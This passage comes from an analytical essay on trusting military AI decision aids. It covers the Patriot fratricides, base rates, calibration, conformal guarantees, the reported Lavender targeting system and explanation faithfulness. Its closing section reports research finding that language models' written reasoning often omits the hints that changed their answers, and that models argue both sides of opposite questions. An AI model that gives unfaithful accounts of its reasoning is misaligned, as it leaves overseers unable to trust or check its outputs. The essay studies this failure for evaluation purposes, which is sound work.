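Twelve years after Dhahran, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The Patriot is a weapon system and more automated than most decision aids, but its crews faced the same problem as a commander using one. A computer identified an object, and they had very little time to decide whether to trust the identification.

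On the night of 22 March 2003, the crew of a Patriot missile battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was descending toward its base in Kuwait, killing both men on board. The battery's computer recognised anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, partly by how they fly and partly by their failure to answer a coded radio signal known as identification friend or foe (IFF). According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the criteria were very broad because they reflected the many such missiles available worldwide. The Tornado met them as it descended. Its IFF equipment had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler form of IFF, and its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

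The Ministry of Defence found that the Army had trained its crews to react quickly and trust the system, and that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. The Ministry says the crew had about a minute, but Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says they had less than ten seconds. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, led the human performance study that the Army ordered after the shootings. MANPRINT is the Army's programme for designing systems around the people who use them.

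Commanders then had the launchers put on standby so that nobody could fire without a second look. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how the system then reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist, an error that investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference between radars. An officer at battalion headquarters told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor looked for a missile, but found and destroyed a US Navy F/A-18.

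Much of this was known beforehand. Operational tests had shown that the Patriot's automated logic could misclassify what it was tracking. Hawley reports that developers never fully corrected the problem in software upgrades, and that the information didn't reach operator training or crew procedures. Users either weren't told or did little about it. The Army assumed that operators would make up for the errors, and never tested that assumption. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, found that the encrypted form of IFF had performed very poorly. The board wasn't surprised, because the same thing had happened in many training exercises, but it was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it.

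Hawley had also warned the Army himself. In 1992 he wrote a paper that drew on research into automation in other fields and argued against relying on the Patriot's automatic mode. He argued that people are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right. He also distrusted the software, because an engineer at the main contractor had told him that the automatic logic was adapted from Safeguard, an earlier system built to fight a nuclear war at the edge of space. He expected it to misidentify objects in the lower and far more crowded airspace where the Patriot works. The developers he spoke to weren't persuaded, and the paper stayed unpublished. After the shootings, a member of the investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything.

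This is Hawley's own account, and people remember the warnings that came true. Still, the test results support him on misclassification, and his claims are modest. He thinks human factors specialists can predict very well what kinds of errors a system will produce, but can predict their number and timing only very weakly.

Before the war, the Army did not know how often the failure would occur. It had expected heavy missile attacks, but there were only nine ballistic missiles among some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board estimated that, with about 60 Patriot fire units in the area, batteries had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very unlikely failure could kill someone. Hawley divides the two shootings by the Patriot's 11 engagements and gets 18%. Dividing them by the number of flights gives about one in 20,500. By the 3/n rule, showing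 before the war that the rate was below one in 20,500 flights would have required about 61,500 flights past a battery without a shooting, more than the whole war provided.

There may also have been conditions that nobody had tested. In MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), Theodore Postol of MIT suggested that batteries placed close together had picked up one another's radar signals and produced false targets, and John Pike of the think tank GlobalSecurity.org said that the Army had never planned to operate so many so close together. This was a hypothesis, not an official finding, though it fits with the interference that Hawley describes in the F/A-18 case.

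Investigators disagreed about how to describe the failure region even after the Tornado was shot down. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's IFF transponder and found that the battery's crew had followed existing procedures. The British board listed the transponder fault as one of several factors, including the broad criteria, the training, the rules of engagement and the missing communications. The American finding implies that an army should look out for aircraft with broken transponders, while the British one implies that it should look out for anything descending toward an isolated battery. The Defense Science Board said there was often too little data to establish exact causes.

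The Patriot case both complicates and supports the view that knowing when a system fails is enough. Testers had found the failure, but the knowledge did not reach the crews, so a map of failures in a test report is no substitute for including it in crew training. The case supports the view because the crews lacked exactly the kind of knowledge that Wood recommends. A case-level explanation of the Tornado's label would have read something like "descending toward the battery, no IFF reply". This would have been accurate, but it would also have described a real missile. It could have helped only a crew that already knew how often friendly aircraft failed to reply.

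The Army has since added incidents like those of 2003 to its training, and it teaches crews to question the system's classifications. But Hawley reports that similar incidents still occurred in later operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script and crews met situations they hadn't trained for. A scripted test covers only the conditions its writers thought of, and the list of ten conditions had the same problem.

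### Evidence that an envelope held

An army will want to claim after a war that its map of failure regions was right, and the Patriot's history shows how unreliable such claims can be. President George H. W. Bush announced in 1991 that the system had shot down 41 of 42 Scuds. A congressional investigation concluded a year later that it had destroyed no more than four of 47, according to MIT Technology Review. The evidence was better in 2003, because other sensors had observed eight of the nine missile engagements well enough for the Defense Science Board to call them successes. The Board judged the ninth a probable success. Even if all nine were successes, they show only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate was below about 28%.

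To do better, the army would have to write down the envelope before the fighting starts, including the software version, the conditions and the error rate it expects in each. Otherwise it can redraw the boundary afterwards so that every failure lies outside it. During the war, somebody has to log every output, including those that commanders rejected, as well as the vehicles that the aid missed and the conditions in each case. The log would show how often units used the aid outside its envelope. It would also provide the denominator needed to turn a count of failures into a rate, which Pan and colleagues stress.

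They illustrate this with self-driving cars. Companies that test such cars on California's roads report each time a car leaves autonomous mode, along with the miles it has driven. The data cover 479 events at four companies between December 2017 and November 2019. Ranking the companies by total events gives a different order from ranking them by events per mile. The events also come in clusters. When Pan and colleagues treated Waymo's events as independent, its rate seemed to be falling slightly, but once they allowed for the clustering, they could not distinguish the trend from no change.

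Armies will find it harder than car companies to learn the truth about each case. Suppose the launcher aid's envelope specified a 2% error rate in open desert by day, and after the war investigators draw 400 of its labels from the log at random. They identify 250 of the vehicles and find that the aid mislabeled nine. They can't identify the other 150, which had burned out, driven away, or stood on ground that the enemy still held. The aid's error rate on the sample could be anywhere from about 2%, if it was right about all 150, to about 40%, if it was wrong about all of them. Investigators could narrow the range by studying a small number of the unresolved cases as thoroughly as they can, with captured records and interviews, but they shouldn't rely on the aid's own label to settle any of them.

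It also matters who, if anyone, keeps the record. In 1991, American commanders decided not to use the portable data recorders available for the Patriot because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli commanders used them, and their recordings exposed the clock error.

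## Can an error rate justify one decision?

Even a perfect record of errors describes many cases, but the commander has to decide about one lorry. Suppose the launcher aid is working in towns by day and its envelope holds exactly, so it misses 10% of launchers and wrongly flags 10% of other vehicles. If one vehicle in 20 is a launcher, only 32% of the aid's flags are right, though the commander might expect 90%. Among 1,000 vehicles, the aid flags 45 of the 50 launchers and 95 of the 950 other vehicles, so only 45 of its 140 flags are right.

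The envelope alone doesn't give this figure, because the figure also depends on how common launchers are. Statisticians call that the base rate.

| Launchers among vehicles | True flags per 1,000 vehicles | False flags per 1,000 vehicles | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 1 in 20 | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 1 in 100 | 9 | 99 | 8% |

The army has to find the base rate somewhere else, and that rate changes during a war. If the commander's side destroys 40 of the 50 launchers, the aid's error rates stay the same, but only about one flag in 12 is now right. Staff could try to estimate the base rate from the flags themselves. If an aid with these error rates flags 14% of vehicles, they would infer that 5% are launchers. But if the aid actually flags 12% of other vehicles instead of 10%, only 2.6% are launchers, and a flag is right 16% of the time, about half as often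 as staff would have calculated.

Whether a 32% chance is high enough depends on what she wants to do. Sending a second drone to every flagged vehicle means about three trips for each launcher found, which many armies would accept. If the second drone's sensor is as accurate as the aid and makes its mistakes independently, a second flag raises the chance to 81%, by the same multiplication of odds that applies to the analyst's report. So an error rate can justify a step toward a strike, such as sending a second drone, even when it is far from enough to justify the strike itself.

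### Which vehicles to count

The 10% is an average over everything the testers photographed in towns. The lorry is a vehicle in a town, but it is also a covered lorry, a vehicle beside a warehouse, and a vehicle that arrived this morning. Each of these classes has its own error rate and base rate. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek explains in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that an event's probability can change depending on how we classify it.

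Hájek argues that the reference class problem isn't limited to frequentism, which defines a probability as how often something happens in a class of cases. Other interpretations have their own versions of it, including the one that treats probabilities as personal degrees of belief. A commander who says "I'm 70% sure" still has to choose which facts about the lorry to base that on. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly argues that choosing an interpretation doesn't solve the problem, because people need to know which objective considerations should constrain their beliefs.

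Narrower classes match the lorry more closely but contain fewer test images, and the narrowest contains only this lorry, so somebody has to decide when to stop dividing. According to a University of Kent blog post, Edward Cheng proposed in 2009 that courts choose between classes with statistical tools such as Akaike's Information Criterion, which rewards a model for fitting the data and penalises it for each extra parameter.

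The aid got 60 of the 600 town images wrong. Suppose that 60 of the 600 show vehicles beside warehouses. If the aid got nine of those warehouse images wrong, the criterion keeps all the town images in one class, and the commander's error rate for the lorry is 10%. If it got ten wrong, the criterion puts the warehouse images in a class of their own, and her error rate is 17%. The method is consistent, as the blog post says, and it stops a staff officer from picking whichever class suits him, but with so few warehouse images, a single one can still change the answer.

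More data helps, but only up to a point. According to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025), nobody can find or even verify the ideal reference class with finite data and computation, because the requirement for an ideal class covers every possible way of dividing the cases.

### Confidence scores and abstention

A confidence score is more specific to a single case than an error rate from a test table, because the aid computes the score from the image itself. Two lorries in the same street might get 95% and 60%, though they belong to the same row of the table. The score is still an error rate, but for cases that the aid treats alike, so it gives more information about the decision than an envelope does and less than an explanation would.

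A calibrated confidence score also depends on the base rate. If half the vehicles in the test were launchers, a score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. In a town where one vehicle in 20 is a launcher, the odds for the same image are 9 to 19, or a 32% probability. Engineers can make this correction in the software if somebody gives them the local base rate.

An aid that gives a score can also decline to answer when the score is low, which researchers call selective prediction. In an invented example, the aid abstains on 200 of the 1,000 town vehicles, including 15 of the 45 launchers it would have flagged correctly and 80 of the 95 vehicles it would have flagged wrongly. That leaves 30 true flags and 15 false ones, so a flag is now right 67% of the time. The error rate on the labels the aid still gives falls from 10% to about 2%, but a third of its flags are still false, and analysts have to examine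 200 more vehicles, 17 of which are launchers. Abstaining is worthwhile only if there are enough analysts to examine those vehicles.

A score that is calibrated on average can still mislead in particular conditions, as the 91% did at night, and abstention doesn't fix this. Suppose the aid prints 80% beside 200 of its flags and 160 of them are right, so the score is calibrated. All 100 of the flagged vehicles in the open were launchers, but only 60 of the 100 beside warehouses were. For a flagged vehicle beside a warehouse, the commander reads 80% when she should believe 60%. An aid that abstains below 75% will still show her this flag, because the printed score is 80%. An enemy who learns of the weakness will park his decoys beside warehouses.

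### A guarantee for every case

Could a statistician guarantee the error rate for each case, not just on average? The best-known results are about estimating quantities rather than assigning labels, so suppose an aid estimates how many people are inside a building and gives a range.

Engineers can use a method called split conformal prediction to produce such ranges for any model, even one that nobody understands. They set aside 99 buildings with known numbers of occupants, compare the aid's estimates with those numbers, and rank the errors by size. If the 95th smallest error is 12 people, the aid prints its estimate plus or minus 12. At least 95% of these ranges will contain the true number, as long as the new buildings come from the same population as the 99.

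That 95% is an average over buildings. If schools that shelter displaced families make up 5% of buildings, the ranges could be right for every other building and wrong for every one of these schools. A commander looking at such a school wants the 95% to hold for it. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes earlier statisticians' proof that if a method guarantees 95% for every individual case and assumes nothing about the data, its ranges are infinitely wide on average, except for cases that recur exactly. Without an assumption such as smoothness, nobody can rule out a sudden jump in the numbers at this kind of building.

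Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker requirement:

For every group G that makes up at least a share δ of cases, the prediction set C(X) contains the correct answer Y with probability at least 1 − α, written P(Y ∈ C(X) | X ∈ G) ≥ 1 − α.

Here X is the aid's data on a building, Y is the true number of people in it, C(X) is the printed range, and α is the share of misses the army will tolerate. If α is 5% and δ is 10%, the ranges must contain the true number at least 95% of the time in every group that includes at least a tenth of the buildings, even groups nobody has thought of.

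The engineers can meet this requirement crudely by making the ranges wide enough to be right 99.5% of the time overall. Even if all the misses fall in one group that contains a tenth of the buildings, that group's miss rate is at most 5%. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better if the features vary continuously. For groups that contain one building in a thousand, the ranges would have to be right 99.995% of the time. At that level, split conformal prediction can give only an infinite range with fewer than 19,999 counted buildings.

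The result is less discouraging if the army names the groups in advance. With 99 counted buildings of each of ten types, the aid can give a separate margin for each type, perhaps 6 people for houses and 40 for schools, and the 95% guarantee then holds within every type. Barber and colleagues show that more flexible families of groups also work if they are simple enough for the amount of data. Later methods mostly relax the requirement or add an assumption. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) mentions one that assumes the errors follow a particular kind of distribution.

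Something similar is possible for confidence scores. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, call a predictor multicalibrated if its scores are calibrated within every group in a chosen collection. The collection can be very large, and the groups can overlap. Their algorithm finds a group in which some score is wrong on average, corrects the score for that group, and repeats until it finds no more errors of this kind. If "beside a warehouse" is in the collection, the algorithm will split the misleading 80% into scores near 100% and 60%. These corrections needn't make the predictor less accurate overall.

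Each group must be large enough, and the data must show which cases belong to it. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it rises steeply as groups get smaller. Halving the size of the smallest group multiplies the examples needed by 64 in the simplest version of the bound, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues improve on. They also think it unreasonable to expect accuracy for a group that people can identify only afterwards. If nothing in the images distinguishes the 95 wrongly flagged vehicles from the 45 launchers, "vehicles that turned out to be harmless" is such a group, and the commander needs a different sensor because more statistics won't help.

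### Gatecrashers

Some legal philosophers would hesitate to rely on a 95% score from the aid even if the score were calibrated in every group that anybody could name. In a standard example, 1,000 people watch a rodeo, but the organisers sold only 50 tickets. The organisers sue a randomly chosen spectator for sneaking in. He is 95% likely to have done it, yet almost nobody thinks a court should find against him on that evidence. Courts do accept eyewitness testimony, which is probably wrong more than 5% of the time.

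Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that a court needs individualised evidence, meaning evidence causally connected to the fact in dispute. A witness saw the man climb the fence because he climbed it, but his climbing the fence doesn't explain why the organisers sold 50 tickets. In 2012, David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed a related test called sensitivity. Evidence is sensitive if it would probably have been different had the claim been false. If the man had bought one of the 50 tickets, the statistics would be the same, but the witness would probably not have reported seeing him on the fence.

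The launcher aid's flag does fairly well on this test. It comes from an image of this lorry, and if the lorry were a tanker, there is a 90% chance that the aid wouldn't have flagged it. Even so, the flag is right only 32% of the time. Now suppose a reliable informant tells the commander that 19 of the 20 covered vehicles in a street are launchers and the other is a baker's van, but doesn't know which one is the van. She can be 95% sure that any given vehicle is a launcher, though the report would be the same if she were looking at the van. Sensitive evidence can therefore be less likely to be right than insensitive evidence.

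A court has to decide on the evidence it has heard, but a commander can often get more. If she has an hour, she should have somebody look under the covers. If the vehicles will fire in two minutes and she can't tell them apart, the objection to statistics is much weaker. A court that rules against a defendant blames him for something, while a strike is meant to stop an attack and doesn't imply that the baker did anything wrong. She would have to weigh his death as expected civilian harm. The puzzle gives her a strong reason to look first, but it doesn't rule out acting on numbers.

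Enoch, Spectre and Fisher also make an argument about incentives that applies better to war. If courts punished spectators for gatecrashing on the basis of ticket statistics, a spectator who paid would be as likely to lose in court as one who didn't, so the law would give spectators little reason to pay. Similarly, if an army strikes people because of where they live or how often they change phones, civilians gain little safety by staying out of the fighting, and the law of armed conflict depends on their having that safety.

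An explanation can reveal that evidence is insensitive. If the commander learns that the aid reacted to mud on the wheels, she can see that it would also have flagged a farmer's muddy lorry. But testers can find this out without an explanation, by counting how often the aid flags muddy civilian lorries. The evidence is sensitive, roughly, if the aid rarely flags the harmless vehicles that look most like hostile ones. Testers who take their harmless vehicles from clean city streets will therefore measure the wrong false flag rate.

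### Lavender

The best-known report of an army relying on an error rate in this way concerns Lavender, an AI system that Israel used in Gaza. In *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the magazine +972 and the news site Local Call, six Israeli intelligence officers said the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Ynet, an Israeli news site, relayed their account that the army approved Lavender's extensive use after the intelligence unit checked a random sample and concluded that the system was 90% accurate. According to the extract in Longreads (2024), officers didn't have to examine thoroughly why the machine had marked someone, or look at the raw intelligence. One source normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure the target was male.

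The Israeli military disputes this. According to *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026), it said in June 2024 that Lavender is a database for organising and cross-referencing intelligence, and that being listed there doesn't make a person a lawful target. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes the military as rejecting "outright" the claim that its AI tools served a policy of killing tens of thousands of people. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that nobody can fully judge the reports without access to the military's systems.

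If the 90% is accurate, it most likely means that nine marks in ten were right. Wrongly marking 10% of non-members would have produced some 200,000 false marks in a population of about two million, but Lavender made 37,000 marks in total. So the reported figure probably already accounts for the base rate, unlike the launcher aid's 10%. It still implies about 3,700 wrong marks. It also comes from the military's own check, which no outsider has audited, and a check against intelligence files can't catch an error that is also in the files.

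The average may also hide large differences between marks. Common Dreams quotes one of +972's sources, an officer called B., as saying that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a suspect had given his phone to "his son, his older brother, or just a random man". An officer could have checked for this kind of failure by looking for evidence of who was using the phone. Checking that the target was male would have missed it, because the people given the phones were also male. To catch these errors, officers needed to know that the system followed phones and to have more than 20 seconds for each mark, but they didn't need an explanation of each one.

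The threshold for marking someone as a target matters too. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, a September 2026 interview, the lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak describe Lavender as giving each person in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. Both criticize the system and rely on press investigations. Rehak says that when the military had aircraft available but had run out of targets for the day, it lowered the score at which someone became a target. If he is right, one error rate can't describe all the marks. As an invented example, the 20,000 highest-scoring marks might be 95% right and the next 17,000 only 84% right. The average would still be about 90%, but a person in the second group would be about three times as likely to be there by mistake.

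Rehak also says that Lavender learned from a few confirmed militants and ranked everyone else by resemblance to them. The NZ Herald describes the resulting score as the percentage likelihood that a person belongs to a militant group. But a resemblance score can't be read as a probability until someone has checked it against known cases, including people known not to be militants.

Evidence about the inputs suggests that the scores may also have been insensitive. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. According to *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day*, Human Rights Watch's review of military publications described methods that link people to armed groups through social connections, shared chat groups, or frequent changes of phone or address. The organisation cautioned that it couldn't fully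 establish Lavender's inputs. Families who had fled their homes would have changed addresses and borrowed phones whether or not they included a fighter. An accuracy figure from before the war, or from its first days, would be little help in judging their scores.

An army can also make mistakes at steps other than deciding whether a man belongs to an armed group. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) applies the duty to verify targets separately to legal qualification, classification, and identification or location. The 90% covers classification at most. If the army also found the right man in the right building 90% of the time, and the two kinds of error were independent, both steps would succeed 81% of the time.

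Outside the Beltway's *Israel Used AI Machine ‘Lavender’ To Target Hamas* quotes one of the officers who defended Lavender, saying he had more faith in a "statistical mechanism" than in a grieving soldier. This is a serious argument because the alternative was tired and angry people, who also make mistakes. It would support using Lavender's marks if analysts who built each case by hand were wrong more than 10% of the time, but the reports don't include that figure. It also doesn't justify spending only 20 seconds on the check, since a second source can help even if the machine is better than one analyst.

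The dispute revived in September 2026, when Abraham and Rachel Szor's documentary *NAZA*, with testimony from 24 anonymous Israeli soldiers, won a prize at the Venice Film Festival. An Israeli television journalist doubted that the filmmakers could have verified the claims, and Abraham said they had (Times of Israel, *‘NAZA’ director accuses Israeli media of ignoring Gaza civilian deaths*, 2026). In a rebuttal published on 1 October, the military said that Lavender helps researchers identify and prioritise potential targets but doesn't approve them, and that the soldiers in the film discussed only the early stages of the process (David Israel, *Israeli military rejects documentary's claims of deliberate civilian targeting*, 2026). It also said that it had examined hundreds of incidents in which strikes may have gone wrong.

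Hundreds of investigated incidents don't yield an error rate, because investigators choose incidents where something seems to have gone wrong. To measure one, the army would need to check a random sample of marks independently, as with the launcher aid's log. TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale*, a hostile account by Turkey's state broadcaster, relays a +972 report that when the military killed someone Lavender had marked, it recorded that person as a terrorist. If that is true, the records would count every wrong mark that led to a death as correct, which would raise Lavender's measured accuracy.

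## Do explanations report what the system actually did?

An explanation can show a commander something an error rate can't, such as that the aid reacted to mud, or that a system followed a phone whose owner had lent it to his brother. It can do this only if it is faithful, meaning that it reports what actually determined the output. If the aid reacted to the mud but the display highlights the cylinder, she will spend her few minutes on the wrong part of the image.

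The commander can't tell whether an explanation is faithful just by looking at it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is whether an explanation seems coherent to people. A cylinder is a more plausible sign of a launcher than mud, so the commander may well prefer the explanation that cites the cylinder, even though it is unfaithful. Engineers have to test faithfulness by experiment, usually by changing something and checking whether the output changes as the explanation implies.

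Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explaining black boxes is a mistake and that the explanations "must be wrong". An explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model, and nobody would need the black box. An explanation that matches it 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases. This is a strong objection to a simplified model meant to reproduce the aid's behaviour in every case. It is weaker against a claim about one lorry, such as "the label changes if you blank out the cylinder", which can be true even if it leaves out a great deal.

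### Highlights and scores

The most common explanations, feature attributions, score each part of the input by how much it contributed. One method, LIME, makes many copies of the lorry's image with different patches hidden, runs the aid on all of them, and fits a simple linear model to the results. That model's weights are the explanation. Other methods calculate how much the output would change if each pixel changed very slightly, and display the result as a heatmap.

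A third method, SHAP, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. In this invented example, only two things in the image matter:

| Visible in the image | Aid's score for "launcher" |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Cylinder only | 50% |
| Mud only | 30% |
| Both | 90% |

The cylinder adds 40 percentage points if it comes first and 60 if the mud is already there, so SHAP gives it the average, 50. The mud adds 20 if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so it gets 30. The two scores sum to 80, the rise from 10% to 90%.

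Suppose the aid flags anything above 55%. A clean lorry scores 50% and gets no flag, but a commander who reads "mud: 30" may conclude that it would score 60% and still be flagged. SHAP's arithmetic is correct, but two numbers can't describe how the cylinder and the mud jointly affect the score.

Engineers can test an attribution by hiding the highlighted part of the image and checking whether the aid's score falls further than when they hide a random patch of the same size. However, whatever replaces the hidden part can also affect the score. A grey rectangle on a lorry's bed is unlike anything in the training photographs, so the score may fall because of the rectangle rather than because the highlighted part is missing. Painting in an empty bed is better, but the result then depends on how the bed is painted in.

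Another problem with heatmaps is that they show which part of an image the network uses but not how it uses it. In Rudin's example, a photograph of a Siberian husky, the map of evidence for a husky looks essentially the same as the map of evidence for a transverse flute. Rudin complains that researchers usually show only the map for the correct label, which makes the method look more informative than it is. An army can run the same check on the launcher aid by also asking for a map for "something else". If both maps highlight the cylinder, they give the commander no reason to prefer either label.

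A simplified model can also reproduce a system's outputs while relying on different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether someone will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's predictions, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race, since age and criminal history are correlated with race and could produce the same pattern. A simplified model of the launcher aid could mislead engineers in the same way. If every launcher in the photographs had both a cylinder and muddy wheels, a simplified model that uses mud would match the outputs of an aid that uses cylinders. The engineers would need pictures of muddy lorries without cylinders to find out which feature the aid uses.

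### Changed inputs and similar cases

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change that would have produced a different output. Rudin's example is a loan applicant who would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. Such explanations are unusually easy to test, because anyone with access to the system can make the change and run the system again. For example, the claim that a cylinder one metre shorter would have changed the lorry's label is true if the label changes when the system is run with the shorter cylinder.

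A counterfactual explanation may still mislead by omission. Removing the mud might change the label just as a shorter cylinder would, and the software has to choose which change to report. If it looks for the smallest change, it may find one in a few pixels that no human would notice, since image classifiers are known to be vulnerable to such changes. That explanation would be faithful but useless to the commander. Rudin adds that a counterfactual doesn't help people combine the output with information the model never had. Knowing that a shorter cylinder would change the label doesn't tell the commander how far to trust the flag once she hears that the lorry came from a depot.

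Explanations that show similar examples are harder to test, and how faithful they are depends on how the aid works. Some classifiers find the stored images nearest to a new one and take the majority label, so the five nearest images are the reason for the label. A neural network doesn't look up stored images. Software can find the five training images that the network represents most similarly to the new one, but the label came from weights shaped by thousands of images. Engineers could retrain the network without those five and see whether the label changes, though it probably wouldn't, because the network would learn much the same thing from the other images of launchers. The five images may still be useful to an analyst, but they don't show that the network compared the new image with them.

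### Models simple enough to follow

Rudin instead recommends using a model that people can read, because its explanation is the calculation itself and is therefore faithful. One of her examples predicts that someone will be arrested within two years if they are a man aged 18 to 20, are aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or have more than three prior offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. On data from one Florida county, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

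A computer found these rules by minimising

(share of training cases the model gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules).

The number λ sets the penalty for complexity. If λ is 0.01, the computer adds a rule only if the rule removes at least one error in every 100 cases, so it would leave out a rule that corrected eight cases in 1,000. By choosing λ, the designers decide in advance how much accuracy they will give up to have fewer rules.

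Writers disagree about how much accuracy simple models lose in practice. In *Managing Expectations*, a brief on explainable AI in the military for the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, Mohan (2022) describes a trade-off in which simpler systems are easier to explain but perform worse. Rudin calls it a myth that this trade-off is necessary. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped her team find mistakes in the data, which improved the predictions by more than that.

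Neither of them measured this on a targeting system. Rudin's claim is strongest for data that already come as meaningful quantities, such as age or number of arrests. An aid that ranks vehicles by speed, radio emissions and distance from a depot uses such data, so an army should be reluctant to accept an opaque model for it. The launcher aid works from pixels, and Rudin grants that neural networks brought major gains in computer vision, though she thinks designers can build some interpretability into them without losing accuracy.

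She also suggests requiring anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate an interpretable model is on the same task, which would help settle the matter case by case. An army could put that requirement in a contract. Officials would then know how much accuracy they would lose by choosing a model whose reasoning they could follow, and if the loss were a single percentage point, many would accept it.

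### Explanations that language models write

An aid built on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate more, can explain its answers in sentences. It can write out steps before it answers, which researchers call a chain of thought, or justify the answer afterwards when asked. Both read like a staff officer's reasoning, so readers easily assume that the text describes how the model reached its answer.

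*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways a model's written reasoning may fail to report how it reached its answer, with a test for each. First, the model may have already reached its answer and written a justification to fit. Testers plant a clue that changes the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it. Second, the model may need the extra text to work out its answer, even though the words don't describe how it does so. Testers cut or alter the text and see whether the answers get worse, as they should. Third, the exact wording may carry information that a reader can't see. Testers rephrase the text without changing its meaning, and if the model then does worse, the wording carried hidden information.

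Most of the published numbers come from tests that plant clues in the questions. The best-known study is *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, Chen and colleagues put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions, such as a remark suggesting that the user favours one answer. Among the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that left the hint out were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a long explanation is no sign that the model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

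Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. The rate at which they mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and the type of training and the model family predicted it better than size did. Three ways of judging the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so small differences between models are unreliable. The gap between 40% and 90% is much larger than that, so an army can't assume that a result for one model holds for another.

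By a keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. Young suspects that the models suppress mentions of it, though final answers are also shorter and leave out many things. Either way, an officer whose screen shows only the answer will miss most of these mentions.

Planted hints are artificial, and better models may stop following them, which would leave testers with nothing to measure. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary benchmarks without planting anything. One sign is a model arguing for the same answer to two opposite questions. If an aid argues "yes" both when asked whether the northern road is faster than the southern one and when asked whether the southern road is faster, at least one of the arguments can't be what produced the answer.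 Models trained to reason at length did better on these tests but still weren't entirely faithful.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure something closer to what a commander might want, which is whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. They gave 18 models descriptions of, for example, a patient who might have heart disease, and collected each model's answer and explanation. Five other models then had to predict its answer for a similar patient, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is

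(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

If predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the explanation has closed 30% of the gap to perfect accuracy (9 of 30 points). The measured figures ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations a different model wrote for the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign that models have some knowledge of themselves.

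This is the best evidence for written explanations, and it leaves about two thirds of the gap open even for the best models. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the next case wrong after reading them. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, although an officer who had read its explanation would have expected it not to.

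*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) is more sceptical, arguing that these explanations are unlikely to reflect genuine introspection. It also criticises the existing tests. A language model can answer the same question differently on different runs, so one run is poor evidence of what drove an answer, and asking for an explanation can itself change how well the model performs. Mayne and colleagues took one output per question, so some of their misleading cases may be due to chance. But random variation would make any explanation look less useful for prediction, so it probably doesn't account for the gains.

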